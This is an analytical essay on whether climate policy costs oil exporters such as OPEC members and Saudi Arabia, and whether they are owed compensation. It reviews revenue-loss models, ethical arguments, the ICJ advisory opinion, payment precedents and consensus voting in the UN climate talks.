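OPEC's own estimate became the best-known one. In October 1999 Shokri Ghanem, the research director of the OPEC secretariat, warned that the Kyoto targets would cost OPEC members $23 billion a year, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *OGJ Newsletter* (1999). He assumed that the industrialised countries would meet their targets with carbon taxes, which would reduce their oil demand by 6.5 million barrels a day by 2010.

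Davoud Ghasemzadeh and Faten Alawadhi set out OPEC's calculation in the IPCC volume. They gave two results for 2010, each assuming a different OPEC response to the fall in demand.

| | Baseline | OPEC cuts output to support the price | OPEC keeps output up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per barrel (1998 dollars) | $19.4 | $18.8 | $11.2 |
| OPEC output (million barrels a day) | 39.6 | 32.7 | 39.8 |
| OPEC revenue (billion 1998 dollars) | 144.2 | 120.9 | 81.2 |
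| Loss | | 23.3 (16 percent) | 63.0 (44 percent) |

The formula reproduces these percentages only roughly, giving 20 and 42 percent, because the revenue figures are annualised and come to about half of price times output in 2010. But the table shows that the same carbon taxes cost OPEC almost three times as much if it refuses to cut output.

On these figures, OPEC should clearly cut production. Pershing went further, arguing that exporters might be able to prevent any fall in the price by restricting supply, in which case the models overstated their losses. Ghasemzadeh and Alawadhi replied that OPEC could not realistically produce 7 million barrels a day less than planned. To avoid any loss, it would have had to cut more than 10 million barrels a day, while its members were planning to expand capacity. They concluded that the loss would be between $20 billion and $60 billion a year.

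The objection is reasonable, since cartel members have trouble agreeing on who should cut output. But it weakens a compensation claim, because part of the larger sum would result from the exporters' failure to cooperate with one another.

The price falls so far in OPEC's second scenario because OPEC assumed in its model that a 10 percent fall in the price raises oil consumption by only about 1.3 percent. Producers must therefore cut the price sharply to sell the barrels displaced by a carbon tax. Ulrich Bartsch and Benito Müller of the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies, whose paper OPEC was answering, assumed a rise of about 5.5 percent. They considered OPEC's figure more suitable for the short term. Over ten years, people replace their cars and boilers, so the larger figure is easier to defend for a forecast of this kind.

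OPEC's members can also respond by selling more oil at home. A theoretical study, *The Fossil Endgame*, treats climate policy as a contest between consuming countries, which take part of the rent by taxing fuel, and OPEC, which subsidises fuel in its domestic markets. The subsidy lets OPEC avoid part of the harm from the tax, so a model that leaves out domestic sales may overstate the loss.

### Why the Kyoto estimates differed

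Bartsch and Müller found that Kyoto would cost the world's oil producers an average of 12 percent of their projected revenue in 2010. For a group made up mainly of Middle Eastern and North African exporters, the loss would be 10 percent in 2010 and 7 percent in 2020. This group's oil revenue would still grow by 104 percent between 1995 and 2020 under Kyoto, compared with 121 percent without it.

OPEC's economists objected that Bartsch and Müller had been too pessimistic about reserves of conventional oil. If conventional oil is scarce, the world also needs expensive unconventional oil from sources such as oil sands. When demand weakens, companies postpone unconventional projects and the price hardly moves. If conventional oil is plentiful, the same drop in demand lowers the price much further. The criticism was fair, since nobody knew how much conventional oil remained. OPEC's economists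 added that even a loss of 12 to 15 percent would exceed $20 billion a year.

*Petroleum and Natural Gas*, a section of the IPCC's third assessment report of 2001, compared six models of oil exporters' losses. Three expressed the loss as a share of oil revenue in 2010.

| Model | No emissions trading | Trading among industrialised countries | Global trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Cubed | 25 percent | 13 percent | 7 percent |
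| OPEC's model | 17 percent | 10 percent | 8 percent |
| CLIMOX (Bartsch and Müller) | not available | 10 percent | not available |

The other three measured national income or welfare and found smaller percentage losses, as expected, because oil is only part of an economy. The largest was a 3 percent loss of real income.

Without emissions trading, OPEC's model estimated a smaller loss for oil exporters than G-Cubed, an academic model of the world economy, and with global trading their estimates were almost the same. OPEC's model was therefore not an outlier. The assumption about trading affected the estimates more than who had built the model.

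Emissions trading lets a country where cutting emissions is expensive pay another country to cut more, or buy that country's spare permits. Russia and Ukraine had many spare permits because their industry had shrunk after the Soviet Union collapsed. In the studies that Pershing surveyed, industrialised countries needed a carbon price of $41 to $762 per tonne of carbon to meet their targets separately, but only $18 to $160 if they traded. A lower carbon price adds less to the cost of petrol, so oil exporters lose fewer sales.

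The formula helps to separate the loss from lower prices from the loss from lower sales volumes. In G-Cubed, OPEC's revenue fell by 25 percent and the oil price by 17 percent, so the volume OPEC sold must have fallen by about 10 percent. With trading among industrialised countries, the price fell by just over 7 percent and the volume by about 6 percent.

Estimates of exporters' losses depend on the choice of policy as well as the target. European governments charged an average tax of $65 on a barrel of oil products in 1998, but taxed coal and gas very little. OPEC's economists calculated that if industrialised countries redistributed their energy taxes according to carbon content, the price of coal would at least double and carbon dioxide emissions would fall by at least 10 percent, but oil demand would fall by only 0.5 million barrels a day. This reform would have suited OPEC, but the calculation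 also shows that most models assumed a policy that was relatively hard on oil, because they added a carbon tax to existing taxes.

Most of the estimates were probably too high. In the IPCC's third report, Working Group III listed factors that the studies usually left out, including cuts in other greenhouse gases, the carbon that forests absorb, and OPEC's market power, all of which could reduce the loss. In 2001 the United States withdrew from Kyoto, and the parties agreed in Marrakesh to give countries generous credit for forests. Governments therefore carried out a much weaker policy than the one in the models.

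Barnett, Dessai and Webber (2004), in *Will OPEC lose from the Kyoto Protocol?*, reviewed the models after these changes. They questioned the assumptions about oil reserves, innovation and how fast people replace equipment, and concluded that the losses would probably be smaller than forecast. They also expected the losses to differ greatly between OPEC members. The IPCC's *Effect of mitigation on oil prices and oil exporters' revenues*, a section of its 2007 fourth assessment report, gives an example. In a scenario in which other exporters helped OPEC to support the oil price, Qatar lost 3.3 percent of its GDP and Indonesia 0.07 percent.

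### What happened to the forecasts

Two Dutch studies show how quickly a baseline can change. In 2000, researchers working for the Dutch government projected that OPEC would earn $326.7 billion from oil exports in 2010 without Kyoto, and that Kyoto would reduce this by between $52 billion and $95 billion, depending on how OPEC responded. *The Impact of the Kyoto Protocol on the Export Revenues of OPEC* (van der Linden, van der Linde and Hoogeveen, 2004) repeated the estimate with newer IEA projections. Its baseline was $235.3 billion, and its estimated loss was about $13 billion, or 5.6 percent.

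The loss shrank mainly because the United States had left the Kyoto Protocol and the remaining countries could count spare permits and forests toward their targets. The baseline fell because rich economies had grown more slowly than expected and producers outside OPEC were likely to pump more. Those changes cut OPEC's expected income by $91 billion, about seven times as much as Kyoto did. Compensation based on the 2000 study would have paid exporters for income they had already lost to weak growth in their customers' economies.

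Both baselines were far too low. The Dutch researchers had assumed an oil price of $21 a barrel in 2000 dollars, but OPEC's average price in 2010 was about $77, or roughly $61 in 2000 dollars. Their updated forecast of OPEC's output, just under 36 million barrels a day, was close to the actual figure. OPEC's members earned about $750 billion from oil exports in 2010, which is nearly $600 billion in 2000 dollars. With Kyoto in force, OPEC earned about two and a half times the 2004 study's forecast of its earnings without Kyoto.

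Demand from China and other developing countries was the main reason. OPEC's average price later fell from about $109 in 2012 to about $41 in 2016, and was back up to about $100 in 2022.

Climate policy may have reduced the exporters' revenue even though that revenue was high. European rules on cars and biofuels must have displaced some oil, and OPEC might have earned a few percent more without them. But the researchers' price forecasts were off by a factor of three, and with prices that hard to predict, one could hardly tell a loss of 5.6 percent from no loss in the data. The forecasts that OPEC took into the climate talks are therefore not enough to justify a claim for a particular sum in those years.

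### How a low-cost producer could gain

Most models show a loss for OPEC, but Persson, Azar and colleagues (2007) found a possible gain in *Major oil exporters may profit rather than lose, in a carbon-constrained world*. In their model, a worldwide limit on carbon dioxide raised the present value of OPEC's revenue from conventional oil by up to 4 percent. The result depends on what replaces conventional oil as it runs short. Persson and colleagues expected the replacements to be heavy oil and diesel made from coal, which both cause more emissions per barrel than conventional oil.

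Suppose diesel from coal costs $80 a barrel to make and sets the price of all liquid fuel. A carbon price adds $40 to each barrel of coal diesel but only $20 to a barrel of ordinary oil. Coal diesel now costs $120, so drivers will pay up to $120 for oil as well. The oil producer pays the $20 carbon charge and keeps $100, up from $80. But higher fuel prices reduce sales, which helps explain why the net gain in the model was so small.

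The gain disappears if the substitute is clean. For example, if drivers switch to electric cars as soon as oil costs them more than $90 a barrel, the $20 carbon charge must come out of that $90, so the producer keeps at most $70 and is worse off than before. This is the main difference between Persson and colleagues' model and Lindholt's, in which a carbon-free substitute limited the price and OPEC lost 19 percent of its wealth. Lindholt's assumption now looks more realistic, at least for road transport, because electric cars have become much cheaper since 2007, while diesel made from coal has remained a niche product outside China and South Africa.

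Low production costs limit an exporter's losses. In a version of Lindholt's model without a cartel, the Kyoto targets reduce OPEC's oil wealth by about 15 percent and that of higher-cost producers, which earn less rent per barrel, by about 30 percent. Bartsch and Müller found a similar pattern across regions. Latin America, where they expected much unconventional oil, lost 27 percent of its projected revenue in 2010, compared with 10 percent for the mainly Middle Eastern and North African group.

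Oil fields also differ in how much carbon dioxide they emit during extraction. In *'Bad' Oil, 'Worse' Oil and Carbon Misallocation*, Coulomb, Henriet and Reitzmann (2021) compared the fields that companies used between 1992 and 2018 with those they would have used if pollution had counted as a cost. They found that the world could have consumed the same amount of oil while emitting at least 10 billion tonnes less carbon dioxide. A climate policy that charged for these emissions would move production towards cheap and relatively clean fields, many of which are in Saudi Arabia, and away from Venezuela's heavy oil.

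Carbon capture, the trapping of carbon dioxide and its storage underground, can also help oil exporters, though mostly indirectly. It is impractical in cars and aircraft, which burn much of the world's oil, but it could work at coal power plants. If governments set a fixed limit on total emissions, every tonne captured at a coal plant leaves room for another tonne from oil. Burning a barrel of oil releases about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so capturing a billion tonnes a year would make room for about 6 million barrels a day. Oil exporters' losses are therefore usually smaller in models with cheap carbon capture, unless capture mainly helps coal or gas replace oil.

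### Estimates for stronger climate policy

Exporters' modelled losses are much larger when governments try to meet the goals of the Paris Agreement than they were under the modest Kyoto targets. In its 2020 submission to the Katowice committee, OPEC estimated that policies to keep warming below 2°C would reduce its members' GDP by 11.1 percent in 2030 and by 16.5 percent in 2040, relative to its own baseline. World GDP would be less than 2.5 percent lower in 2030 and 3.3 percent lower in 2040.

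These losses would not necessarily make OPEC members poorer than they are now. If their economies would otherwise have grown by 2.5 percent a year between 2020 and 2040, a 16.5 percent loss would slow that growth to about 1.6 percent a year. Income per person could still fall in a country with a fast-growing population. The study's baseline came from a 2019 forecast, which was already out of date when OPEC submitted the study because the pandemic had since caused a historic fall in oil demand.

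Researchers without ties to OPEC also expect large losses. *Reframing incentives for Climate Policy Action* (Mercure et al., 2021) found that fossil fuel importers gain from the energy transition and exporters lose, and that both effects are far larger than the cost of dealing with climate change. Much of the gain and loss is a transfer, since an importer that stops buying oil keeps money that an exporter would have received.

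In the IEA's 2021 plan for net zero emissions by 2050, low production costs give oil exporters only limited protection. OPEC's share of the oil market rises from about 37 percent to 52 percent as producers with higher costs close down. But the market shrinks to 24 million barrels a day, so OPEC sells only a little over a third of what it sold before, and at a lower price. The IEA calculated that income per person from oil and gas in producer economies would drop by about 75 percent by the 2030s. The drop is measured from recent income, not from a baseline projection, so these countries would earn less than they did recently.

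Soummane and Al-Sarihi (2023), in *Impacts of Global Climate Policies on Middle Eastern Oil Exporters*, reviewed the literature for KAPSARC, a Saudi energy research centre, and found no consensus among economists on how large the effects would be. KAPSARC, as a Saudi institution, would have had good reason to report an agreed figure if there had been one.

The choice of baseline is as contentious as it was in 2000. OPEC raised its forecast of 2050 oil demand again in June 2026, citing governments' greater emphasis on energy security and affordability, according to Argus Media's *Opec revises 2050 oil demand forecast higher* (2026). In late 2025, the IEA projected that demand would rise to 113 million barrels a day by 2050 if governments kept only the policies already in force, but would peak at about 102 million around 2030 and then decline if they also carried out the policies they had announced.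 An exporter would measure its loss from the higher path. An importer could answer that part of the difference comes from cheaper batteries, which would have reduced oil sales without any new climate policy.

Even forecasts for the current year can be badly wrong. In April 2026 OPEC expected world oil demand to grow by about 1.4 million barrels a day over the year. By October it expected only 0.2 million, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *أوبك تخفض توقعات نمو الطلب العالمي على النفط للشهر السادس توالياً* (2026). For comparison with this revision of 1.2 million barrels a day, the 2004 Dutch study estimated the entire effect of climate policy on world oil demand in 2010 at 1.7 million.

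## Whether oil exporters are owed compensation

Importing states could owe the oil exporters something even if nobody can calculate the sum precisely. Courts award damages for lost earnings although they cannot know what the injured person would have earned. The poor record of the loss forecasts therefore leaves the moral question open. OPEC and Saudi officials usually make their case piece by piece, but their statements imply an argument with four premises:

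1. Climate policy causes the exporters to lose income.
2. The exporters could legitimately expect that income.
3. Those who cause such a loss should make it good.
4. The exporters cannot reasonably bear the loss themselves.

The conclusion follows only if all four are true, and philosophers began to examine them fairly recently. *Equity, Climate Justice and Fossil Fuel Extraction* (2020) noted that debates about climate fairness had mostly concerned who burns fossil fuels, and that the debate about who extracts them was still young. It cited Simon Caney, Alex Lenferna and Chris Armstrong among the few who had written about extraction.

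### Losing customers and being wronged

The exporters can cite the climate convention in support of the first premise. In its preamble, the parties recognised the "special difficulties" that economies dependent on fossil fuels face "as a consequence of action taken on limiting greenhouse gas emissions". Governments that accepted this wording can hardly deny that climate policy causes some loss. OPEC quoted the passage to the International Court of Justice in 2024.

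But exporters also tend to count other losses. At an OPEC conference in Vienna, the Saudi negotiator Mohammad al-Sabban cited a consultants' study that put the cost of climate policy at 5 to 20 percent of Gulf states' GDP, according to Reuters. In the same speech he objected to importers' efforts to depend less on foreign oil. Few people would think a government owed oil sellers anything for promoting electric cars to protect its own supply against another closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Muttitt and Winkler (2026), in *Transitioning away from fossil fuels in a just, orderly and equitable manner*, expect world oil demand to peak by 2030 even without further policy efforts by governments. The first premise is therefore true of only part of the income exporters stand to lose.

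Causing someone a loss doesn't always mean owing them compensation. When a family starts baking its own bread, the local bakery loses a customer but has no claim against the family, because nobody has a right to future customers. An importing country seems just as free to buy less oil.

The exporters can reply that a fuel tax is different, because drivers would have kept buying petrol if their government had not intervened. Governments do sometimes owe redress when they change course. Chris Armstrong, in *Decarbonisation and World Poverty*, imagines a government that announces a highway to a small town called Eastville. People build houses and open businesses there, but after four and a half years the government decides to build the road in the other direction. Many philosophers think the people of Eastville have some claim, because the government encouraged them to invest and then made their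 investments worthless.

### What the exporters could expect

The Eastville argument works for oil only if some authority encouraged the exporters to expect decades of sales. Armstrong considers several possible sources of this encouragement. Oil companies urged poor countries to develop their fields, but paid for most of the exploration themselves. The World Bank lent money for extraction, but stopped financing coal projects in 2010 and oil and gas exploration in 2019. International law also recognises each state's permanent sovereignty over its natural resources, so a state might reasonably have expected to go on using them.

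Importing governments have encouraged the exporters more directly by asking OPEC to pump more oil when prices were high, as the United States did in 2022. This is probably the best evidence for the second premise. However, asking for more oil this year does not commit a government to buying it in twenty years, and the same governments have been signing climate treaties since 1992.

Armstrong's main objection is that an expectation has no moral weight if a person can fulfil it only by doing serious wrong. A thief who expected to go on stealing deserves nothing when the police stop him. Oil producers are more like a farmer whose crops feed people but whose effluent poisons the river that a nearby town uses. Even so, few people would want the town to compensate him for the profit he loses when the law makes him stop dumping.

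The political philosopher Alexander Brown defends a view that would help the exporters. He argues that the important question is whether a public authority created the expectation, and that people can still have a claim to some remedy when the authority is right to disappoint it. Armstrong answers with the case of a government that promises to ignore vandalism against a religious minority and later enforces the law. He argues that the government owes the would-be vandals nothing, though it may owe the minority redress.

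This answer works better against claims over new oil fields than against claims over all the oil an exporter sells. Even under a strict climate policy, the world will burn some oil for decades, and Armstrong accepts that there are good reasons to take it from the Gulf's cheap and productive wells. An exporter does no wrong by expecting to sell that oil. In the earlier example of the European fuel tax, nearly half of the exporter's loss came from a lower price on barrels it still sold. But to claim compensation for that part of the loss, the exporter would need to show that it was entitled to the old price, which was high partly because neither producers nor drivers paid for the damage to the climate.

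The damage is large compared with the rent. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that a tonne of carbon dioxide does about $190 of harm, or about $82 per barrel of oil. The low-cost exporter in the earlier example earned $65 of rent per barrel. If it had to pay for half of the harm and could not pass the cost on, it would keep $24. Armstrong concludes that any fair measure of compensation would have to value oil at much less than its market price.

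He also concedes that producers may have a good claim for investments they made before the effects of fossil fuels on the climate became widely known, which he dates to roughly the late 1980s. In practice, this would help the exporters that need it least. Saudi Arabia developed its largest fields long before then and has earned back the cost many times over, while most of the poor countries that have recently found oil or gas invested fully aware of the risk.

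### Who does the harm and who collects the tax

The third premise has some appeal that doesn't depend on anyone's expectations. A stable climate benefits everybody, so it seems unfair to make whoever happens to own the oil pay to protect it. In *Climate change, equity, and stranded assets*, a paper for the charity Oxfam America, Simon Caney compares oil with forests. Under the REDD programme, donors pay developing countries to leave trees standing. Leaving oil in the ground also protects the climate at a cost to its owner, and Caney notes that unextracted fuel might be easier to measure than the carbon in a forest.

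The comparison with REDD supports paying countries for restraint, but the Gulf exporters have not offered to limit their oil sales. A forest country receives REDD money for giving up logging. Saudi Arabia has asked for help because other countries are buying less oil, while it remains free to sell as much as it can.

Exporters can also deny that they cause the harm. In its written statement to the International Court of Justice, Saudi Arabia (2024) pointed out that states report the emissions released on their own territory, and that no treaty requires them to count those from the fuel they export. On this view, Germany is responsible for a German driver's emissions. But if Germany alone is responsible, it also has the duty to stop them, and it is hard to see why it should compensate its supplier when it does. The supplier's claim is even weaker if it shares the responsibility.

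The exporters have a better argument about which fuels importers tax. OPEC has complained for decades that importing governments make more from a barrel of oil than the countries that produce it. In 1998, European taxes on a barrel of oil products averaged $65, more than five times the price of OPEC's crude, which was about $12. Al-Sabban called importers' policies "biased against oil producers", and he had a point about coal, which European governments barely taxed even though it does more damage to the climate. Governments that earn a lot from taxing petrol have reasons besides the climate to keep the tax high.

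This is a good reason to tax coal properly, but it does not entitle oil producers to compensation. European drivers pay most of the tax, and a government may tax what its own residents consume. In 2017 Saudi Arabia imposed a 100 percent tax on tobacco and energy drinks without compensating the foreign companies that made them. Europe's heavy fuel taxes are also much older than its climate policy, so no exporter could have expected to sell there untaxed.

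### What the International Court of Justice said

In March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what duties states have to protect the climate, and what the legal consequences are if they breach them. The court issued an advisory opinion on 23 July 2025, which carries great authority but does not bind states as a judgment would. All 15 judges supported it, according to Carbon Brief's *ICJ*.

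OPEC and Saudi Arabia had urged the court to look only at the climate treaties, which they described as a special system that excludes the general law on states' responsibility. OPEC added that this system "does not include liability or damages". It also told the court that its members had accepted their treaty commitments despite the hardships.

They made these arguments to defend against claims for climate damage, but they also undermine the exporters' own claim. If the treaties exclude liability, importers are not liable for lost oil income either. An exporter that knowingly accepted the hardship will also find it harder to argue that the hardship is more than it can reasonably bear. Neither statement asked for compensation, though the Saudi one mentioned response measures and quoted the kingdom's 2023 appeal for support against "the negative effects of climate-change policies".

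According to the United Nations text of the opinion, the judges found that the ordinary rules on responsibility apply when a state breaches a climate treaty, and rejected the idea that the treaties are a closed system. The court considered the production of fossil fuels as well as their use. It found that a state may commit an internationally wrongful act if it fails to protect the climate, "including through fossil fuel production", exploration licences and subsidies.

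The court held that states breach the law when they fail in their duty to protect the climate, but it did not declare oil production itself unlawful. A court would have to decide case by case whether a particular producer had breached that duty. IISD's *Historic International Court of Justice Opinion Confirms States’ Climate Obligations* nevertheless concluded that producing states are now "on notice" and that any expansion carries a greater legal risk. An exporter that opens new fields after July 2025 can therefore hardly claim a legitimate expectation of selling the oil. The Saudi argument about exported emissions is also weaker, because the opinion covers conduct that contributes to emissions without directly causing them.

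The opinion gives exporters little support for claims of their own. Some governments wanted the court to consider harm from lawful acts as well as from breaches of law, but the judges declined because the General Assembly had not asked about it. A fuel tax is normally lawful, so exporters' losses from one fall under the question the court declined to consider.

Even if an importer had breached Article 4.8 of the convention, an exporter seeking compensation would have to prove what the court called "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the loss. That would be difficult, because the importer could still have adopted the same tax after considering the exporter's situation.

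Exporters could also face claims themselves. The court held that each injured state may separately pursue every state whose wrongful acts damaged the climate. An island state losing land to the sea could in principle seek reparation from an oil producer, but it would have to prove that the producer broke international law and that this caused the harm, and find a court with jurisdiction.

### Rich exporters and poor exporters

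The fourth premise is about what an exporter can afford. Al-Sabban told the Vienna conference that Saudi Arabia would pay its "fair share" towards dealing with climate change, but no more. A country's fair share depends partly on how much it relies on oil and partly on how rich it is, which are different things. The revenue figures below come from Muttitt and Winkler, and the income groups are the World Bank's.

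| Country | Oil and gas share of state revenue, 2021 (percent) | Income group |
|---|---|---|
| Libya | 97 | Upper middle |
| Iraq | 88 | Upper middle |
| South Sudan | 86 | Low |
| Timor-Leste | 80 | Lower middle |
| Saudi Arabia | 58 | High |
| Canada | 2 | High |
| United States | 0.2 | High |

Muttitt and Winkler conclude that countries heavily dependent on fossil fuels need more time to change, because building other industries generally takes decades. They recommend finance only for low- and middle-income countries. Under this approach, Saudi Arabia would have a claim to more time but not to money.

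Caney reaches a similar result by asking who should be allowed to extract the oil, gas and coal that the world can still safely burn. He gives most weight to how developed a country is, how much it has already extracted and benefited from doing so, and what other resources it could live on. A country that has already gained more from fossil fuels has a weaker claim to further gains. Caney would not count gains a country needed to reach a decent standard of living against it, but Kuwait and Saudi Arabia passed that point long ago.

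One objection is that earlier generations did much of the extracting, often without knowing the consequences. Caney replies that people alive today still enjoy the benefits, so it is fair to take these into account. The Saudi government made a similar argument to the International Court of Justice, saying that industrialised countries should carry more of the burden partly because they had gained early advantages from the activities that caused climate change. That reasoning also applies to oil wealth, so the Saudi government would struggle to reject Caney's reply.

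Saudi Arabia could answer that it has less saved than it appears to. Its sovereign wealth fund managed about $900 billion at the end of 2024, but much of that was invested at home and some was in Aramco shares, which would lose value along with oil. This is a real difficulty, but it comes partly from the government's own investment choices, and South Sudan has no such fund.

Armstrong argues that poor exporters should receive help, but for a different reason. The UN's 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development calls on states to cooperate in helping developing countries advance. If climate policy closes a poor country's main route out of poverty, richer countries have a duty to help it find another. They owe the same help to equally poor countries that never had oil, but not to wealthy exporters, whose citizens are already comfortable.

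Armstrong argues that the cost should fall on those who helped to cause the problem and those who can best afford it. Since the late 1980s, rich exporters have used up a large part of the fossil fuel that the world could safely burn, knowing that there was a limit. He concludes that they should bear a substantial share of the cost of helping poor exporters that can no longer develop in the same way. Saudi Arabia would then be one of the states that pay.

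The form the help should take is less clear. Caney suggests either letting the poorest countries extract some of the remaining fuel or compensating them for leaving it in the ground. Armstrong doubts that extraction would be enough, because poor countries probably hold more fossil fuel than the world can safely burn, and some of it is coal. Caney also warns that cash may never reach anyone beyond a small ruling elite, which is a serious risk in a country such as Equatorial Guinea, where the same president has governed since 1979.

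The sums are also very large. Armstrong cites an estimate by Sivan Kartha of the Stockholm Environment Institute that owners of unburned fossil fuels could forgo tens of trillions of dollars worldwide. In 2013 Nigeria alone earned more than $70 billion from oil, while all of sub-Saharan Africa received $26 billion in aid. Climate Compatible Growth's *Global Community Support LLMIC Fossil Fuel Producers* calls for a rapid burst of support for poorer producers, beyond existing climate finance. Armstrong prefers changes to trade rules, such as lower tariffs on food and textiles and looser patent protection, which would help poor countries with and without oil and would not require calculating losses.

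### When governments have paid

Armstrong accepts that a climate deal may require paying rich exporters that have no right to compensation. Governments have sometimes paid others to give up a harmful product, usually for practical as well as moral reasons.

| Case | Recipient | Purpose | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| German coal law, 2020 | Two power companies | Closing lignite plants early | Up to €4.35 billion |
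| Multilateral Fund, since 1991 | Developing countries and their factories | Giving up chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | More than $4 billion |
| Yasuní, 2007 to 2013 | Ecuador | Leaving oil in the ground | $3.6 billion sought, about $13 million received |

Germany's parliament decided in 2020 to end coal power by 2038 at the latest. The government promised two power companies, RWE and LEAG, €2.6 billion and €1.75 billion for closing plants that burn lignite, a soft and highly polluting coal. In return, the companies gave up their right to sue. The country's exit from nuclear power had already shown how expensive lawsuits could be. Parliament extended the lives of nuclear reactors in 2010, then reversed the decision after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2016 that power companies were owed compensation for some of the investments they had made between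 the two decisions, and the government settled with them in 2021 for about €2.4 billion.

The reactor owners were in a similar position to the people of Eastville. They held German licences, and the German parliament first encouraged them to invest and then made them shut their reactors. A foreign oil producer has no comparable relationship with Germany, which has never ordered it to close a well. Even the coal payments raised the problem of choosing a baseline. The European Commission, which polices state subsidies in the EU, questioned whether Germany should pay for profits the plants might have earned far in the future. It approved RWE's share only in December 2023.

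The Multilateral Fund belongs to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. China and India refused to join without financial help, and their growing production of refrigerators could have cancelled out everyone else's cuts. In 1990 the industrialised countries agreed to pay developing countries' extra costs of giving up the chemicals, including those of retiring factories early. In 1999 the fund approved $150 million for China and $82 million for India to shut down their production of CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals. Chemical companies in rich countries received nothing from the fund, and some profited by selling substitutes.

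The United States at first opposed the fund because it feared that developing countries would use it as a precedent in the climate talks. It dropped its opposition after the parties stated in writing that the fund did not prejudge arrangements for other environmental problems. The cost was also modest, at $160 million for the first three years and up to $240 million if China and India joined. The fund is the closest thing oil exporters have to a precedent, because it paid producers to close profitable factories. But it paid only developing countries that used little of the chemicals, and only for changes they made themselves.

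In both cases the payers needed something that only the recipients could give. Germany wanted to avoid lawsuits, and the industrialised countries wanted China and India in the treaty. But an importing country can reduce its oil use without exporters' consent. Exporters can offer only cooperation in the negotiations or a promise to leave oil in the ground.

Ecuador offered to leave untouched a field at Yasuní that held about 850 million barrels of oil, or roughly ten days of world consumption at the time. It calculated that this would avoid 407 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. In return it wanted $3.6 billion over 13 years, which was less than $9 a tonne. From 2010 the UN Development Programme ran a trust fund for the money, which was to go mainly to renewable energy and conservation. Donors would receive certificates that entitled them to a refund if Ecuador ever drilled.

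Germany had been the most promising donor, and members of all parties in its parliament had supported the idea in 2008. Two years later a new development minister, Dirk Niebel, refused to contribute. He did not want to pay a country for doing nothing, and he feared that others would make similar demands. Donors also had reason to doubt the deal. Correa kept a plan for drilling ready throughout, a refund would not undo the emissions if drilling went ahead, and other producers could easily replace ten days' worth of oil.

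After the plan collapsed in 2013, Correa said the world had failed Ecuador, and the state oil company began pumping in 2016. In a referendum in August 2023, about 59 percent of Ecuadorian voters chose to stop the drilling, although nobody was offering to pay them for it. The government closed the first well a year later and said it would need until about 2029 to close the rest.

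## How a few states can block decisions in the climate talks

The climate talks work by consensus because the parties could not agree on any other method. Other governments can therefore hardly get a COP decision about oil without Saudi Arabia's consent, so the exporters' cooperation has some value to them even if the claim to compensation is weak.

### The voting rule the parties never adopted

The convention required the first COP, held in Berlin in 1995, to adopt rules of procedure by consensus. The secretariat modelled its draft on earlier environmental treaties, and most of it was routine, except for draft rule 42, on voting. UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Rules of Procedure* (1996) contains two versions of this rule in square brackets, which mark text that the parties have not agreed on. Under Alternative A, the parties would try to reach consensus and, if every effort failed, decide by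 a two-thirds majority. Under Alternative B, they would decide all matters of substance by consensus, except for financial matters, which would go to a two-thirds vote.

A last-resort vote is normal in UN bodies. Governments could also have held one while negotiating the convention itself, but never did. *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* (Depledge, 2024) reports that before Berlin several OPEC members, mainly Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, began to argue against any such vote. American lobbyists with links to fossil fuel and car companies advised them and openly passed notes to their delegates during meetings. The chair, the Argentine diplomat Raúl Estrada Oyuela, eventually barred anyone without a government badge from the floor. The voting rule mattered to the exporters because Germany and the small island states had already tabled drafts of a protocol with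 binding emission limits, and a consensus requirement would let the exporters block it.

*Decades of Systematic Obstructionism* (Depledge, De Pryck and Roberts, 2023) holds Saudi Arabia largely responsible for the missing voting rule, but donor countries also contributed. The United States and France wanted consensus on financial decisions, while developing countries wanted to vote on them. The United States and some EU countries rejected a compromise that would have required separate majorities of donors and recipients. OPEC then proposed a three-quarters majority for all decisions, including financial ones. Developing countries liked the idea, but it had no chance because donors would have lost every vote. Angela Merkel, who presided over the conference as Germany's environment minister, could not break the deadlock.

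The parties have applied the draft rules at every COP since, except for rule 42. Adopting either version of that rule would take consensus, so any state that prefers to have no voting rule can block both by objecting.

The table shows how much this matters to a small group. It assumes that all 197 member states vote. The EU is the 198th party, but it can vote only in place of its members.

| Type of decision | Votes needed to pass | Opponents needed to stop it |
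|---|---|---|
| COP decision by consensus | No vote | Two or three in practice, sometimes one |
| Two-thirds vote under Alternative A | 132 | 66 |
| Amendment to one of the treaties (three quarters) | 148 | 50 |
| Overruling a chair on a point of order (majority) | 99 | 99 |

Under Alternative A, even all 22 members of the Arab Group would have only a third of the votes needed to stop a decision. The exporters would have to persuade dozens of other developing countries to vote with them, including some that want stronger climate policy.

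### What counts as an objection

Consensus in the UN means that nobody formally objects. The UNFCCC's *Guide for Presiding Officers* (2017) quotes a 2002 legal opinion that a state can join a consensus without favouring every part of the text. The state can disassociate itself from a paragraph or put its own interpretation on record, and the decision still stands. *Unanimity or standing aside* (2023) contrasts this option with the common reading of consensus as unanimity. Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, has taken the strict view that all parties must agree on "every word, every comma, every full stop".

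In practice, the number of objectors needed to stop a decision has varied with the chair and the occasion. When governments adopted the convention in 1992, a handful of states, mainly OPEC members, waved their nameplates in protest, but the chair went ahead. In Copenhagen in 2009, six objectors stopped the COP from adopting the accord. A year later in Cancún, the Mexican president of the COP, Patricia Espinosa, overruled Bolivia and declared that "consensus does not mean unanimity". In Doha in 2012, the president was from Qatar, then an OPEC member, and he declared new Kyoto targets adopted while Russia, backed by Belarus and Ukraine, was asking to speak.

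A conference president who overrules an objection takes a risk. The risk was smaller in Cancún because Bolivia objected alone and nearly everyone else wanted the agreement. A president who ignored Saudi Arabia could face protests from the whole Arab Group and lose its cooperation on the remaining items. Even Russia, which had only two supporters when it was overruled in Doha, retaliated effectively the following year.

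### What the chair can do, and rule 16

The chair opens and closes meetings, decides who speaks, and rules on points of order, which are complaints about how the meeting is being run. Delegates can appeal against such a ruling and overturn it by majority vote, but they very rarely do. In June 2013, a Polish chair called for a show of hands on one of his rulings, and so many delegations abstained that Depledge suspects they did not know what to do.

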